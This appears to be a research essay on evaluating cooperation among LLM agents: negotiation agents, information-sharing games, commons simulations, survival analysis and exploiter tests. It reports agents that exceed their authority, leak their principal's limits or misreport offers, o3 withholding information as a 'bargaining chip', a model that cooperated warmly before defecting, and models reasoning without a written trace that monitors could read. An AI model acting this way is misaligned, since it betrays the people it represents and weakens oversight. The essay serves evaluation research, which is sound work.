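| Staying within its authority | Selling for $370 without asking |
| Confidentiality | Telling the buyer that the owner would take $300 |
| Candour | Asking the owner to approve $370 when the buyer has offered $340 |
| Diligence | In a dispute with a company, accepting a refusal without escalating it |

The main score covers the first three. An episode counts as a success if the agent breaches none of them and reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away. The buyer or company on the other side follows fixed rules and exploits whatever the agent reveals. A simple rule-based agent that never disclosed its limit succeeded in 92% of scenarios and gained an average of 70% of the available surplus. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the agent gained nothing.

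The 17 language models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75% of scenarios. They reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which involved at least one breach of the three main duties. A test that only counted agreements would have recorded all 13,755 as cooperation. The models were open-weight, with at most 120 billion parameters and little or no reasoning enabled, so the strongest current models may do considerably better.

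In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit during the negotiation. For example, if the bicycle's owner raised the minimum from $300 to $350, a later sale at $320 would meet the old limit but not the new one. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 15% were below the current limit, and most of those (13% of the agreements) still met the old one.

Greater autonomy could make this problem worse. Liu's agents received the new instruction within a negotiation of at most ten turns, while an agent that works for a week without checking in may not see it until after it has made a deal. Experimenters could change the mandate halfway through a run at every level of autonomy and record when the principal changed it, when the agent could first have known, and when the agent committed to a deal. An agent that had already made a valid deal would be honouring a promise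 by keeping to it, even though the principal no longer wanted it. But if the agent made the deal after learning of the change, it would have failed to serve its principal, however stable the agreement was.

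## How can unwillingness to cooperate be told from inability?

An agent can break a promise by accident, or keep one only because it never noticed what it could gain by breaking it. An experimenter who only counts outcomes may therefore mistake a confused agent for a defector, or think an agent is cooperative when it is too weak to exploit its partners.

*CooperBench* (2026) traces failed collaborations between coding agents to gaps in capability. The agents didn't pass on key information, follow through on promises or anticipate what their partners were doing. An unwilling agent would also break its promises, so attributing broken promises to inability requires separate evidence that the agent was trying. Agents can also fail together when none of them has a motive to defect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211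 failed runs on medical questions, coding, finance and other problems. Many of the failures emerged only after agents saw each other's answers, so testing each agent alone would have missed them.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separately tests whether a model can work out what type of opponent it faces and whether it can choose the best response. Exploitation requires both skills, so a model that lacks either could leave a generous partner unexploited through inability rather than restraint.

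Better models make fewer mistakes, but they also notice more opportunities to defect. Suppose three generations of a model are equally willing to defect, and each commits half of the profitable breaches it notices.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an accidental breach | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Runs where it notices a profitable breach | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Runs with a deliberate breach | 1% | 5% | 30% |
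| All runs with a breach | 21% | 13% | 31% |

The total falls from 21% to 13% between the weak and the middling model, even though deliberate breaches rise fivefold. The strong model does worse than the fall in the total would suggest.

### A game in which helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, 2026) tried to separate unwillingness from inability by removing every reason not to help. Ten copies of a model play for twenty rounds. Between them, the agents start with 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times.

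An agent can send information for free and keeps its own copy. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping, but its instructions are to maximise the group's revenue. The agent gains nothing by withholding information, so withholding is not defection in the usual sense.

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece from every holder, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. The program averaged 204 because, as information spread, some agents already held the pieces they needed.

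The researchers ran each of eight models five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 132, and o3-mini averaged 103, while the more capable o3 averaged 34. Eight models are too few to show how cooperation relates to capability in general. All eight are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### Automating half of the exchange

A low score could mean that agents refused to share, or that they asked for the wrong things and forgot to submit. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece each round, and the agents decide whether to reply. With automated replies, the system truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. The table gives the results as percentages of the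 program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Unaided | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |

o3 and o3-mini did nearly everything right when the system replied for them, but did badly when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared information readily, but lost more from imperfect requests and submissions.

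The result for o3-mini doesn't fit this explanation well. With perfect requests, its output fell by two-thirds, from 103 tasks to about 35, when it should have risen or at worst stayed the same. Yet o3-mini had answered 94.6% of requests when working unaided.

The withholding explanation still has some merit, because a task is worthless until all four pieces arrive, so a modest drop in helpfulness could do a lot of damage. With automated requests, o3-mini's reply rate fell to 76.5%. If each piece arrived independently at the observed reply rates, an agent would get all four 80% of the time in the unaided runs but only 34% of the time with automated requests.

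But o3-mini also submitted a smaller share of its own finished tasks, down from 95.4% to 60.7%. Submitting a finished task earns the agent money and helps the group, so reluctance to help others can't explain this drop. Withholding is an even weaker explanation for GPT-5-mini's results. When requests were automated, it answered a larger share of them (65.0%, up from 45.4%), but its output fell from 79 tasks to 38.

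Automation therefore seems to have changed the task as well as isolating one part of it. Each round, agents had to deal with a request for every missing piece from everyone who needed it. The requests may also have read differently, because agents that wrote their own sometimes proposed a swap, which an automatic request presumably didn't.

Yadav and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They come closest in their appendix, where they double the group to twenty agents and conclude that agents in larger groups struggle to process requests and submit tasks on time. Such overload would fit o3-mini's behaviour, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The appendix shows o3-mini's submission rate falling from 95.4% to 46.8% in the larger group. For all eight models, however, the twenty-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical maximum, so it apparently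 isn't a submission rate. As a share of the theoretical maximum, o3-mini's completed tasks fell only slightly, from 51% to 47%.

The appendix also gives a second reply rate, 70.5% instead of 94.6%, for what seem to be the same unaided runs of o3-mini. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini became slightly more helpful when the system automated its requests.

A follow-up could settle much of this by automating submission too, so that unsubmitted tasks can't lower the score. It could also vary the number of requests per round. If o3-mini replied to nearly all of them when it got five but ignored many when it got fifty, overload would be the likely cause.

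High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to be both willing and able to share to reach 99.1%, whereas o3-mini's 17.2% could come from a lack of either. The case that o3 was unwilling is stronger, because it answered only about 60% of requests whether or not the system automated the requesting. But o3 also left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted in both conditions, and it submitted all of them when the system took over replying.

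### What the remedies reveal

Paying an agent to share should help if it is unwilling, while clearer instructions should help more if it is confused. Yadav and colleagues tried both, and also tried hiding how the other agents were doing. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden standings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
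| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send information to anyone who asked, and submit tasks as soon as they could. It nearly doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, which had seemed unwilling to cooperate in the automated runs. One possible reason is that the protocol corrects confusion, both in agents that can't organise their requests and in agents that can but wrongly believe they should bargain.

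The bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. It nearly tripled o3's output, which is the best evidence in the table that o3 lacked motivation. But an agent also learns from a bonus that sharing is wanted. o3's reply rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the percentage of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, even though the bonus paid nothing for submitting. A useful control would display a running count of each agent's shares without paying for them. If that worked as well as the bonus, the agents needed a reminder rather than an incentive. The bonus helped o3-mini less than either of the other changes did, which is another reason to doubt that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate.

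Hiding the standings is the least informative of the three, because the researchers also removed public system messages and the agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts. The ordinary prompt shows a board with every agent's earnings, which may encourage agents to compete despite the instruction to maximise group revenue. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled after the changes, though only to 25 tasks. Any of the removals could be the reason, as could the shorter prompt. Yadav and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4 got worse because it relied on public signs of progress, but its margins of error with and without the board overlap, so it may not have got worse at all.

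### How far written reasoning shows motive

The other evidence against o3 comes from its private thoughts. Every agent had to write these down each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 entries for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries contained such phrases, and its runs averaged only 27 completed tasks. The automated runs gave o3 and o3-mini the same diagnosis, but only o3's entries support it.

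Keyword searches are crude. One pattern was the word "leverage" alone, which would also match an agent that wanted to leverage everyone's data for the good of the group. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead uses a language model to look for 17 kinds of justification, such as maximising total welfare or conforming to a norm.

The agents' private thoughts may also have come after their actions, not before them as the paper describes. The response format in the published prompt lists the actions first, so an agent following it would be explaining choices it had already written down. The analysis also compares averages for whole models, so it doesn't show that an agent which wrote about withholding refused a request in the same round. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) offers a better template, based on poker. It tests whether an agent carries out the decision it states,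 then whether that decision follows from its reasoning, and finds that the problem is between the reasoning and the decision.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal information that outcomes don't. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperated and talked warmly for nine rounds, then defected in the tenth. Its written reasoning had become steadily more self-interested over those nine rounds. The researchers chose this single episode as an illustration, but an experimenter who had read the reasoning would have been less surprised by the defection. Reasoning is also more credible when it changes with the incentives. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), precautionary or pre-emptive thinking rose from 27.9% to 34.4% of private entries when the game became multipolar.

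An agent's written reasoning can omit causes of its behavior. Perrault and Wilder found that GLM 5.3 treated a partner noticeably differently because of a fact about the partner that the model's reasoning didn't clearly mention as a cause. They advise researchers to infer an agent's preferences from its choices as well as read its reasoning.

Newer models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models and found that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.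 Deciding to withhold information takes far less thought than solving such problems.

Models may also be getting better at controlling what they do write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little of this control. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it, and that better base models reason more without writing anything down.

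A written plan to withhold cooperation is worth taking seriously, especially if the agent then follows it. The absence of such a plan was never strong evidence that an agent is willing to cooperate, and that evidence gets weaker with each generation of models.

### Comprehension checks and scripted players

A comprehension check tests whether agents understand the game, but easy questions provide little evidence of this. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* asked its five models 3,600 questions about the rules, and they answered every one correctly. The answers were numbers printed in the prompt, so, as the paper notes, the result shows that the agents read the rules, "not that they can use them".

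Better questions require the agent to work something out. In the information game, an experimenter could ask whether sending a piece to someone who needs it changes the agent's own revenue (it doesn't), and how it changes the group's. For a shared computing budget, the experimenter could ask how much an agent could draw today without anyone noticing. Using separate copies of the agent for these questions is safest, since asking an agent about undetected overdrawing could prompt it to try this.

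An agent may answer correctly and still play badly, so its play needs a check as well. Scripted players, which follow fixed rules, make this fairly simple. Suppose nine scripted agents always keep to their share of the budget and never retaliate, and a scripted selfish player in the tenth place can take 40 extra credits. The experimenter puts the model in that place and tells it to get as much as possible for itself. If it gets close to 40 extra credits under this instruction and takes none under its ordinary one, it was showing restraint. If it gets only five when it is trying, its good record in ordinary runs says little about a stronger successor. (A model might also hold back because it dislikes the instruction, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the skill.)

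Scripted partners would help in the information game too. Yadav and colleagues filled all ten places with copies of one model, so an agent that began to haggle could provoke the others to do the same. If a single model played with nine scripted helpers instead, it would have nobody to retaliate against.

Scripts can also test the method itself. An experimenter could write a player that never refuses to share but handles only five messages a turn, and submits its tasks only if it reaches the end of the list. It should do well when replies are automated, because it would have no requests to answer, but it would fall behind and do badly when requests are automated. This would match o3-mini's pattern, even though the scripted player is always willing to share.

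## What do cooperation rates, breakdown times and recovery show?

After checking that agents can do the task, an experimenter has to summarise hundreds of rounds of behaviour in a few numbers. The most common is the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that were cooperative.

The same cooperation rate can result from brief lapses or from a lasting breakdown. Suppose ten groups of agents each share a computing budget for 100 days, and a day counts as cooperative if everyone in the group keeps to their share. The groups cooperate on 900 of the combined 1,000 days, a rate of 90%. Every group might have lapsed on ten scattered days and returned to normal the next day each time. Or nine groups might never have lapsed, while the tenth broke down on the first day and never recovered.

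Listing each group's own rate distinguishes these two cases. But a group with ten scattered lapses and a group that cooperates for 90 days and then stops for good both have a rate of 90%, so the rate alone doesn't show which pattern occurred.

A high cooperation rate can also come from agents that keep cooperating when exploited. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had small open-weight models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Models trained to reason at length cooperated 49 percentage points less often just after a partner exploited them than just after both players cooperated. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such training, cooperated 28 points more often after exploitation. An agent like this raises the cooperation rate, but a selfish partner could continue to exploit it. Researchers can check for this by reporting the rate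 separately for each move the partner could have made in the previous round.

### Time to breakdown

The time until an arrangement breaks down is more informative, but groups still cooperating when the experiment ends have no observed breakdown time. In a separate experiment with ten-round games, Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which each agent first defected, and recorded 11 for agents that never defected. Averaging these numbers can mislead, because if half the agents defect in round 1 and half never defect, the average is 6, the same as if every agent had first defected in round 6.

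A run that ends without a breakdown is "censored", meaning that its breakdown time is unknown but later than the last observation. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study closes. They use survival analysis, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains using cancer studies. Applied to cooperation, survival *S*(*t*) is the probability that a group is still cooperating after time *t*. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that a group which has lasted until *t* breaks down then.

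The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored runs for as long as they last. Each time a breakdown occurs, it multiplies the previous survival estimate by the share of groups that got through:

*S*(*t*ⱼ) = *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ),

where *n*ⱼ is the number of groups still cooperating and under observation just before *t*ⱼ, and *d*ⱼ is the number that break down at *t*ⱼ.

Suppose an experimenter plans to watch ten groups for 12 days. Cooperation breaks down in one group on day 3, in two on day 6 and in one on day 10. A server fault ends another group's run on day 4, while its agents are still cooperating. The other five groups cooperate until the end.

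| Day | Groups under observation | Breakdowns | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.675 × 5/6 = 56.3% |

The four groups that broke down lasted 6.25 days on average, but this is a poor summary because it leaves out the groups that were not seen to break down. The restricted mean survival time is better. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as average survival up to a chosen point, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. Over the 12 days here, the area is 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.675 + 2 × 0.5625, or about 9.5 days.

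All this assumes that censored groups were no more likely to break down than the others. If the server failed because agents in conflict flooded it with requests, the lost run was probably close to a breakdown, and the estimate of 56.3% is too high. The same applies to runs that stop when the agents use up their text allowance, if agents in conflict write more.

Breakdown times, unlike the survival rate alone, can help show whether the groups that survive a test are still at risk of breaking down. Suppose two models each keep 60% of their groups together for 12 days. One model's breakdowns all happen on the first day, while the other's are spread evenly over the 12 days. In a longer test, the second model would probably lose more groups, while the first might lose none.

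Early and late failures may also have different causes. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested patience, which raises the same problem of timing. An agent could take one point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. Among agents that gave in during the first few steps, 42.6% gave a reason based on impulse or craving, compared with 16.0% near the end, when fatigue and calculations of costs and benefits were more common. (The agents' stated reasons may not be the real ones, and many were playing an assigned character, such as a child.)

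Bogdanov and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how each experimental condition changed the hazard. A version for cooperation could be

log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = αₜ + β₁ × autonomy + β₂ × capability + β₃ × autonomy × capability,

where αₜ allows the risk to differ from step to step. If autonomy is 0 with a supervisor and 1 without, and capability is 0 for the weaker model, a β₁ of 0.69 means that removing the supervisor doubles the weaker model's odds of a breakdown at each step. β₃ is the interaction between autonomy and capability. Each group should count as one observation, because agents that can see each other defect don't fail independently.

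Counting the first defection as the point when cooperation breaks down works fairly well for people, who often cooperate for several rounds and then start defecting. Jung and colleagues found that language models often defect at odd moments and then return to cooperation, so a rule such as "three defections in five rounds" may work better for them.

Experiments with people show why the length of a test matters. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The typical first defection came earlier each day for several days, then its timing stabilized after about a week. Researchers would have missed this shift if they had stopped after one day, and might have expected it to continue if they had stopped after three. Agents that remember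 earlier games could change in a similar way.

### Survival in a shared lake

In GovSim, the simulation behind the fishing experiment by Piatti and colleagues, survival time is the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons, up to twelve. GPT-4o groups averaged 9.3 months, or 6.6 when the greedy newcomer joined. Those averages include runs that lasted all twelve months, so the failed runs alone must have averaged about 6.2 months, or 3.9 with the newcomer.

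The newcomer arrived after three months, so many of the failures in the second set must have come soon after its arrival or even before it, when it can't have caused them. A better measure would count the time to failure from the newcomer's arrival and include only groups that are still sustaining the resource at that point.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, adding newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and mixing different models in one group. The table gives averages from at most five runs per group.

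| Group of five | Months survived (maximum 12) | Catch per agent (maximum 120 tons) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Four GPT-4-turbo, one GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |

In groups made up only of their own copies, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 were almost indistinguishable. With one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the lake collapsed within four months for the GPT-4-turbo agents but lasted the full year for the DeepSeek-V3 agents.

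In both mixed groups, GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first month, before the agents could talk, and cut back after the others objected. The GPT-4-turbo groups may have collapsed because they then settled on the usual limit of ten tons each. If GPT-4o-mini takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take ten each, 40 tons remain, which double to 80. If every agent then took ten tons a month, the stock would fall to 60, then to 20, and to nothing in the fourth month. To save the lake, the agents would have had to set a limit below ten tons each.

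Survival time also doesn't measure how much the agents gained from cooperating. GPT-4o groups lasted the full year but caught only 59% of what the lake could have provided. Equality scores can be high even when cooperation fails. Five GPT-4o-mini agents scored a perfect 100 for equality because they each took 20 tons, which emptied the lake in a month.

A group's survival time may be low because its agents miscalculate how much they can safely take. Curvo and colleagues tested a prompt meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. It told them how much they could take without reducing next month's stock, and GPT-4o-mini groups survived twelve months instead of one. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that most of the benefit of such prompts came from the numbers in them. Silverio also found that a newer model with 14 billion parameters could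 sustain the resource, so the original scores are an outdated guide to what small models can do.

Another difficulty is deciding who has to survive for a run to count as a success. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the fishing simulation harsher. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round, and one that can't cover this from its catch or savings starves and is out for the rest of the run. With plenty of fish, 72.5% of runs reached the end with at least one agent left, but only 52.5% did so without any agent starving.

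Even the stricter measure combines very different outcomes. In some of Rehm's runs, agents could pass laws, including laws that exiled members. When fish were scarce, extra time to reason and a shared reserve each raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). All eleven successful groups with extra reasoning time removed members, while ten of the eleven with the reserve kept all five agents. Anyone testing whether an arrangement holds should therefore report how many of its original members remain.

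### Recovery after a disruption

Cooperative resilience is how well a group's welfare withstands a disruption and recovers from it. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, measure it by comparing a disrupted run with a reference run in which nothing goes wrong. They first choose a measure of welfare, such as the number of fish left. If the disruption comes after *a* steps, welfare reaches its lowest point *b* steps later, and observation ends *c* steps after that, the score is

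(*a* + *Fb* + *Gc*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

*F* is the group's total welfare from the disruption to the lowest point, divided by the reference total for the same period. *G* is the same ratio for the period from the lowest point to the end. If no welfare is lost, *F*, *G* and the score all equal 1.

Suppose a disruption hits at step 20, welfare is lowest at step 30, and the run ends at step 50. The group has 60% of its reference welfare during the decline and 80% during the recovery. Its score is (20 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20)/50 = 0.84.

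A later paper, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), prints the formula differently. It defines *F* and *G* as integrals of the welfare ratio over time, which the formula then multiplies by time again. In the example, a group that lost nothing would have *F* = 10 and *G* = 20, and would score 10.4. The paper gives 1 as the score for matching the reference, so this is probably a misprint. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) repeats this formula. Dividing each integral by the length of its period fixes the problem, and gives the same result as the 2024 definition whenever the reference is constant.

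Even with the correct formula, the score depends heavily on when the disruption happens, because every step before it receives full marks. If the same losses began at step 170 of a 200-step run, the score would rise from 0.84 to 0.96. Researchers should either disrupt every group at the same step or score only the steps after the disruption. The second method gives 22/30, or 0.73, in both cases.

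Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine the scores from successive disruptions by averaging them and rewarding improvement. With two disruptions, they multiply the average by one plus the change in score. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. One that scores 0.9 and then 0.7 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although it kept more of its welfare overall. This makes sense for studying whether groups learn from disruptions, but someone who mainly wants to know how much welfare was lost needs the separate scores.

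A harmonic mean combines different measures of welfare, so a low score on any one of them lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. If three measures score 1 and the fourth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 5) = 0.5, while the ordinary average is 0.8.

### People and GPT-4 agents under the same shocks

The 2025 study compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game of picking apples from six trees. Apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. A greedy bot picked apples throughout. Each of the nine scenarios also had one, two or three sudden shocks, which removed apples with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran all nine with and without communication, and scored the apples and trees remaining, how equally players shared the apples,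 and how long they went between apples.

People who could communicate were the most resilient, but people did well even without communication. GPT-4 groups that couldn't communicate did much worse as the shocks became more severe. Communication helped GPT-4 groups in the intermediate scenarios, but not enough to match people, and their scores still fell sharply when shocks were both frequent and severe. The GPT-4 groups shared apples about as equally as people did and ate about as regularly, but they tended to take the last apples.

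We can infer little about current agents from these results, because GPT-4 is several generations old and had to play from a written description of the map. The results are also hard to interpret because both people and agents went from the mildest scenario to the harshest, so groups had the most experience when they faced the worst shocks. People's scores may have stayed steady because harsher shocks didn't affect them much, or because practice made up for the harm. Randomising the order would separate these explanations.

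### Why groups need a common baseline

The 2024 study compared each kind of agent with its own undisturbed runs. This can make a group that performs poorly look resilient. Suppose group A normally keeps 50 apples on the trees and has 40 after a shock, while group B normally keeps 10 and has 9. Relative to their own baselines, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.9, because B had few apples to lose.

For the comparison with people, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore used one baseline for everyone. They averaged the undisturbed runs in each of the four conditions (people and GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication), took the median of each average over time, and then took the median of those four numbers. If the common baseline were 30 apples, A would score 1.33 and B 0.3.

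A common baseline shows that A is better off, but it mixes resilience with how well the groups were doing before the shock. B's 0.3 mostly reflects its poor management in normal times. It seems best to report both scores. The common baseline should also stay fixed once the study begins, since a median of all the groups changes whenever somebody adds a group. In a test of autonomy, the baseline for every level could come from undisturbed runs at the lowest level.

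### Choosing the disruptions

Tests need more than one kind of disruption, because the ranking of agents can depend on which kind is used. In the 2024 study, agents trained by trial and error generally coped better than GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents did better when greedy bots joined for a while. The GPT-4 agents seemed to change how they harvested after the bots left, while the trained agents carried on as before.

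The size of a disruption also matters, and small and large ones can have opposite effects. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, delayed messages between agents playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma. As the delay grew, agents began exploiting partners that were slow to respond, and mutual cooperation fell. With very long delays, there were fewer cycles of exploitation, and cooperation rose again. An experiment comparing only no delay with a very long one could have missed most of the drop in cooperation.

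A disruption should also be survivable. Rehm tested two reductions in the number of fish the lake could support. The milder one left just enough fish to feed all five agents for the whole run if they saved some early on. Under the harsher one, fishing alone could not feed them all. When agents had no power to make laws, both reductions lowered the share of runs with any survivors at the end from 72.5% to 20%. The milder reduction is the better test of whether agents can keep an arrangement going, because good planning would have saved everyone. Experimenters can check that a disruption is survivable by running it on scripted agents that follow a sensible plan.

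Shocks can also easily penalize careful groups by accident. The apple shocks removed a percentage of the apples but spared the last one on each tree, so a group that had left ten apples on every tree could lose dozens, while a group that had left one on each would lose nothing. Removing a fixed number from every group would treat them more equally, though a group with very few apples left might not survive it.

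For a test of autonomy, the most useful disruptions are those the agents could meet in ordinary use. If the agents share a computing budget, the experimenter might halve the daily refill, replace one agent with a stronger model, or take a supervisor offline. The agents' arrangement needs time to form before the disruption, and the timing should vary between runs so that agents can't learn when to expect it. Some runs could include a warning to test whether the group prepares.

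### A perfect record without temptation

A group can score perfectly on all these measures because nothing ever tested it. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 credits a day but have only enough work to use 400. They keep to their shares every day, so their cooperation rate is 100% and no run ends in a breakdown. The experimenter then cuts the budget to 700, the agents still keep to their shares, and the resilience score is 1. These results don't show what the agents would do if they badly needed more credits. An experimenter interpreting them has to know what an agent could have gained by breaking the arrangement, and whether any agent ever tried.

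## How can one test whether defection would pay?

Agents that always cooperate may have nothing to gain by defecting, or they may never have tried it. To find out which is true, someone has to try to profit from defecting.

### How much an agent could gain

Suppose agents 1 to *n* follow strategies *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, where a strategy is a rule for choosing a move after every possible history. Write *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for agent *i*'s expected total payoff, where *s*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. If agent *i* switches to another strategy *s*′ᵢ, its deviation gain is

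*u*ᵢ(*s*′ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

The other agents keep their strategies, but they may still stop cooperating in response to a defection. If their strategies punish defectors, the punishment reduces the gain from defecting. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone. Researchers who write game-playing programs use a closely related measure called exploitability, which *ApproxED* (2023) describes as how much players can benefit from changing only their own strategy.

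In the computer-swapping game with δ = 0.8, A expects 10 points if both agents always cooperate. The table shows how much A would gain or lose by deviating, depending on B's rule.

| B's rule | A defects in round 1, then cooperates | A always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | +1 | +5 |
| Ignore one defection, then defect for good after another | +1 | −1.4 |
| Copy A's last move ("tit for tat") | −0.6 | −3 |
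| Defect for good after any defection (grim) | −7 | −3 |

As long as A cooperates, B cooperates under all four rules, so one can't tell from ordinary runs which rule B follows. Testing B with constant defection would expose the unconditional cooperator. But it would miss the agent that ignores one defection, because only an exploiter that defects less often can profit from that.

Agents may still cooperate when the gain from defecting is positive, but their cooperation then depends on something other than their incentives, such as their training or a failure to notice the opportunity. A more capable successor may not have the same training, or may notice the opportunity.

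### Running the test

No standard procedure exists for agents built on language models, but the following steps seem sensible.

1. Run the group as usual until its arrangement has settled. Save its state, including messages, memories and logs, and record what each agent goes on to earn.
2. Return to the saved state and replace one agent with an exploiter. The exploiter takes over the agent's name, history and permissions, while the other agents carry on as before.
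3. Repeat this with many different exploiters, and in every role. One agent with a profitable breach is enough to end an arrangement.
4. Subtract what the original agent earned from what each exploiter earned.
5. Run the most successful exploiter again from fresh starting points, and report its gain in those new runs.

Keeping the name matters because agents may treat a partner differently when its label changes, as Claude did in the study of welfare regard. The fresh runs correct for luck, since the luckiest of twenty exploiters will appear to have gained something even if all of them have a true gain of zero.

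The simplest exploiters are scripts. One script might overdraw the computing budget once, another might take slightly too much every day, and a third might overdraw only when the service is already slow. The experimenter can also use a language model, tell it how the others behave, and instruct it to earn as much as possible. Either kind of exploiter needs enough rounds to learn what its partners tolerate. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model whose partner always cooperated. In round 14 of one game, the model's inclination to defect surged once it had identified what kind of partner it faced, which a five-round test could have missed.

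A more thorough method is to train an agent to exploit the others. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that fixing the other agents' behaviour turns a game into an ordinary problem for a single learner. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can then search for the best reply. The amount of training needed is also informative, because two groups might lose equally to their best exploiters, but one group's weakness could be much harder to find.

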